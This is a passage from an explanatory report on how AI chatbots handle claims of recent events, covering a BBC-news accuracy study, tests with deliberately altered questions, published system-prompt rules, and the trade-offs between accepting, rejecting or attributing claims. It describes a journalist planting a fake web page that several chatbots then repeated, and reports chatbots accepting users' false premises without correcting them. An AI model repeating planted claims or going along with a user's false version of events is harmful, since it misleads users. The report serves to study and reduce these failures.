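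### How well chatbots answer when they search

With search on, the best chatbots answer most questions about the day's news correctly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026, after all the models' cutoffs. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the articles of each of six BBC News services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). The 2,100 questions covered details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

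Most of this success depended on search. On questions from the US and Canada service, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still got 51–61% right, compared with 20% for guessing, because they knew the background to many stories and could rule out some options. The options also helped when search was on. On one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots answered the same questions without the options.

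The study provides less evidence about whether chatbots still reject real changes. Each question stated the current date, and all five answer options assumed the event had happened, so a chatbot could not reply that it hadn't. The closest measure is the number of errors in which the model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. These made up 123 of the 1,497 errors and about 1% of all answers. They accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but no more than 10% of any other model's. These counts are approximate, because three language models classified the errors and all three agreed in only 54.5% of cases.

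More than 70% of the errors came from the search itself, which found either nothing relevant or a page on the same subject with different details. The second problem matters most for events that are still developing. One question on 17 February asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, but BBC Arabic gave about 180,000. The lower figure was probably an earlier count, so those reports may have been accurate when they came out. GPT-5 then chose the option "10,000", which matched neither figure.

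Figures other than the BBC's were sometimes defensible too. When asked about US tariff revenue in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro found estimates from $240 billion to $320 billion and chose the highest. The BBC had reported $240 billion, so the answer counted as wrong. The test therefore measures agreement with one outlet's reporting. Suzgun and colleagues also asked each question on only one day, so the test does not show how quickly chatbots replace an early figure with a later one.

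### When the user's question contains the false claim

A chatbot that searches the web can still miss a false claim in the question. Suzgun and colleagues gave four of the chatbots 100 questions about real news in which they had altered one fact, and added a sixth option such as "None of the above". In one question, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father had died, but Jackson Jr. was still alive, so the question included a false update. GPT-5 answered with the son's name and did not mention the mistake. In other questions, they altered details such as which organization had published a figure.

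| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all languages: correct | Altered questions: correct | Altered questions: false claim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

Detecting more false claims did not always mean choosing more right answers. Claude detected 78% of the false claims but chose the right option only 46% of the time. Grok 4 detected fewer but chose the right option more often. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to searches that found the correct facts anyway. GPT-5 chose the right option little more often than the 17% expected from guessing.

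The share of false claims a chatbot notices is the better guide to how it handles an invented change. In the Jackson example, GPT-5 gave the son's real name, but its more serious failure was not correcting the false report of his death. Suzgun and colleagues argue that models often accept the user's version of events and then search for information that fits it. A model that searches for the son's birth name, for instance, can find accurate pages without checking whether he has died. The test covered only four days of English-language news, and the researchers regard its results as suggestive, not as error rates for everyday use.

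### An invented page that chatbots repeated

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether search could make chatbots repeat a lie. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing an invented 2026 championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search repeated the claim, but Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

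The page had no competition. Futurism explains that the trick works when the training data doesn't answer a question and the chatbot turns to the web. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that search interest in the subject was flat, which made it easy for one page to dominate the results. The claim didn't override anything the models had learned. One such test can't show whether Claude is better at spotting made-up claims or just slower to accept obscure ones, including true ones.

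A second journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to replace Germain as the invented champion. She published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but a chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain suggests that more pages supported his claim by then. These included several blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.

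Notopoulos's page was, in effect, a false update to a claim that was already false. If Germain's explanation is right, the chatbot did not adopt the update because older pages outnumbered hers, and the same effect could delay a genuine update. The explanation would also mean that an article exposing a false claim can strengthen that claim in search results.

Others use the same method for profit. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. False claims are therefore likely to be much more common on subjects where someone can make money from them than in ordinary news.

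### A recent event with only one source

A search is least helpful when only one source reports a recent event. A search can expose a false birthplace for Juan Soto by finding years of profiles that contradict it. But if a page reports that he changed teams an hour ago, older pages are no evidence either way, and the lack of other reports may mean only that journalists have not covered it yet.

How much this silence reveals depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose a second independent report of a real move takes d hours on average and is equally likely to appear in any hour. The chance that none has appeared after h hours is then

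q = e^(−h/d)

If invented moves never get a second independent report, finding no second report multiplies the odds that the move is real by q. In the table, d is 8 hours for a star and 48 hours for a little-known player, which roughly matches the earlier assumptions about missing second reports. The starting odds are the same as before, 21 to 1 for ordinary reporting and 5 to 7 when someone is planting reports.

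| Hours with no second report | Star, ordinary reporting | Little-known player, ordinary reporting | Star, someone planting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 39% |
| 8 | 89% | 95% | 21% |
| 24 | 52% | 93% | 3% |
| 48 | 5% | 89% | under 1% |

After one hour, a search that finds no other reports barely lowers the chance that the planted report is true, from 42% to 39%. After a day, finding no other reports is strong evidence against a star's move but weak evidence against a little-known player's. The right answer can therefore change while the report stays the same, so a chatbot should search again if the user returns to the question later.

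Local events often get little coverage. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots' accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other languages. Many of the Hindi errors concerned village-level incidents or local administration, and the chatbots often relied on English pages with different details. A rule requiring two independent sources would probably reject many true local reports, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

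### What developers tell their models to do

In its published prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic puts the cutoff at the end of May 2026. It repeats the rule, mentioned earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, that Claude should not confirm or deny claims about later events that it can't verify. When a user asks who holds an office, for example, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic also tells Claude to say it "doesn't know rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a name or figure.

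Anthropic sets a different rule for its own notice about the two suspended Claude models. Claude should confirm those events if a user asks, and look for newer information when it can search. Claude should therefore accept a change that Anthropic vouches for and withhold judgment on claims it can't check.

The published text leaves out important details about searching. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these prompts, quotes a reply in which Claude listed its web search and citation guidelines among instructions that Anthropic does not publish. The public rules therefore cover what Claude should do when it can't verify a claim, but not how much evidence it needs to consider one verified.

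xAI's published instructions for Grok take a different approach. A version from 17 November 2025, quoted by Suzgun and colleagues, tells the model that its knowledge is "continuously updated" and has "no strict knowledge cutoff". This describes Grok with search better than it describes the model alone. With search turned off, Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per 25 questions about US and Canadian news. If the model took the instruction literally, it would have little reason to suspect that its own answers were out of date.

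OpenAI's guidance is more general. The 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). On a help page for software developers, OpenAI recommends its search tools for covering events after a model's cutoff.

Instructions about a cutoff also need to give the right date. In the OpenAI forum post *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4's built-in instructions gave a cutoff of June 2024 and that the model would not reliably state later facts. Another user replied that the model could recall news up to June 2025 without searching. If both are right, the wrong date kept the model from using about a year of its knowledge.

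None of this shows which instructions work best. OpenAI and Google did not publish the system prompts for the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 chatbots in the study by Suzgun and colleagues. Even for Claude and Grok, whose prompts are public, differences in training data and search systems could explain the differences in performance.

### Choosing a response

A chatbot can respond to a change claim in five main ways. Each reduces at least one of the two basic errors but has a drawback.

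| Response | Error it reduces | Main cost | What nobody appears to have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim | Rejecting genuine updates | Repeats fabricated updates | How often users meet fabricated updates |
| Reject the claim | Accepting fabricated updates | Denies genuine updates | How often current chatbots deny real events |
| Abstain | Accepting fabricated updates, and denying genuine ones | Withholds true answers | The effect of Anthropic's rule on either error |
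| Search for independent sources | Both, if such sources exist | Takes time and can find planted pages | The effect on each error for real changes |
| Report the claim with its source and date | Both, if the reader takes note of them | Spreads the claim even if it is false | How far readers then believe it |

Accepting a claim makes sense when planted reports are rare and a mistake would do little harm. If believing a falsehood does ten times the harm of missing an update, the claim needs a 91% chance of being true, as worked out earlier. Under the earlier table's assumptions, an unconfirmed report about a star meets that standard for about six hours, and one about a little-known player for about a day and a half. A report from someone who may be planting stories never meets it without further evidence.

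Outright rejection is hard to justify from memory alone when the claimed change came after the model's cutoff. It withholds as much true news as abstaining, and it also misleads the user when the event is real. After the raid on Caracas, ChatGPT would have been unhelpful if it had said it could not confirm the news, but it would not have told the user that the event "didn't happen".

Abstaining is useful when a chatbot can't search or when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the earlier tests of prompts that asked models to check a passage, abstentions replaced many false answers but also many correct ones. If a chatbot can search, abstaining before it does so gives up answers that are often easy to find.

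For most questions about current events, the chatbot should search first. The gain of 31 to 46 points in the BBC test is large, but that test used real news from a widely indexed outlet, with no planted pages. Searching more widely can find corroboration, but it also made Zhang and Stadie's forecasting systems much more likely to find the invented article. Filtering out suspicious pages also removed many genuine ones. Searching therefore reduces both errors only if the system can distinguish separate reporting from copies of the same story.

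If the search finds only one source, the chatbot can attribute the claim to that source without vouching for it. For example, it could answer, "One website reported this morning that Soto has joined the White Sox, but I found no other report." This answer can be true whether or not he has moved, and the user still learns of the possible update and that it is unconfirmed.

This response works only if readers pay attention to the source. Germain told Scientific American that people seldom click the links in AI answers and tend to take the answers at face value. A citation is also not a reliable sign of accuracy. Among the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, those that cited sources more often were not clearly more accurate. A warning in the answer itself will therefore probably help more than a link alone, though no one has measured how much it changes what readers believe.
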